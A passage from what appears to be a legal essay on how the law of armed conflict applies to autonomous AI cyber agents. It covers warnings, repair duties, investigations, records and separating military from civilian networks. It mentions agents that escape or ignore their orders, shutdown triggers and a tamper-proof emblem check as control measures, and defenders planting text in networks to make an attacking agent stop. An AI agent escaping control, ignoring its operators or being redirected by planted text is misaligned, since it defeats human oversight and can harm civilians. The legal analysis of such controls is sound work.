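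A warning must also be "effective". A UN inquiry into the 2006 war in Lebanon found that a force serious about warning civilians should consider how they can act on the warning, and not just drop leaflets. A hospital can do little with a warning that hostile software may be somewhere on its network. Its engineers need to know which files to look for, which accounts the agent created and which flaw it used.

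There is no clear duty to share such details with an enemy. Margulies's proposed duty of repair would extend to enemies where feasible, if necessary through a neutral body with a role like the ICRC's. Margulies concedes that this is the least practicable part of the scheme and the furthest from existing law. The March 2026 researchers want states to agree in advance on how to report agents that misbehave and how to disrupt those that escape.

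The shutdown trigger might be the most useful thing to share, but an enemy could use it to shut down every other agent that responded to it. An operator could avoid this by giving each operation its own trigger, so that disclosing one wouldn't endanger the others.

The duty to investigate suspected war crimes is well established, but it may not cover many failures of cyber agents. Most war crimes require intent, so if an agent wipes a hospital's records by accident, there may be no one to suspect of a crime. Margulies uses the duty of constant care to argue for a wider review, which would also consider whether the state should be using such agents at all. The reviewers would be independent of the chain of command and have access to civilian engineers. They would vary the agent's inputs to find out what caused its decision, and the developers would then have to correct the fault.

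All of this requires records. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had the agents' transcripts, but an agent that ran inside an enemy's network may have left its only logs there. Sending copies home during the operation would solve this, but would also give the defender more traffic to notice.

### The defender's duty to separate military and civilian systems

Article 58 of the Protocol also requires the defending state, "to the maximum extent feasible", to try to move civilians and civilian objects under its control away from military objectives, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions.

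For computer networks, this would mean keeping military systems off the public internet where possible and off hardware that a hospital uses. Complete separation isn't feasible today, because armed forces depend on commercial cables, software and data centres. But an army that rented server space beside a hospital's to save money, when it could afford its own servers, would struggle to show that it had done what was feasible. The state should also help essential civilian services keep backups.

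The ICRC is developing a digital emblem, a cryptographically secured marker that would identify protected systems, such as those of hospitals. An agent could check for the emblem before acting, and its operator could put the same check in a separate program that the agent can't alter. Without that program, the emblem wouldn't stop an agent that ignored its orders. The emblem would also identify hospital systems to criminals.

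Article 58 may restrict how a state deceives an attacking agent. Decoys are generally lawful and can keep an agent away from real systems. But Margulies suggests that a state might breach Article 58 by altering its networks so that an agent can't tell military from civilian ones. In the Second World War, false reports from British intelligence led German bombers to attack populated parts of English cities that they believed were military targets. Quéguiner notes that some lawyers would now consider this deception unlawful. On the same reasoning, a defender may plant text that makes an agent stop, but not text that directs it to attack a clinic.

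Under Article 51(8), attackers must take the precautions in Article 57 even if the defender has breached its own obligations, for example by mixing its military servers with civilian ones.

A state that isolates its air-defence network from civilian systems protects its civilians, but it also makes that network one of the few places where an enemy could lawfully let an agent work unsupervised.
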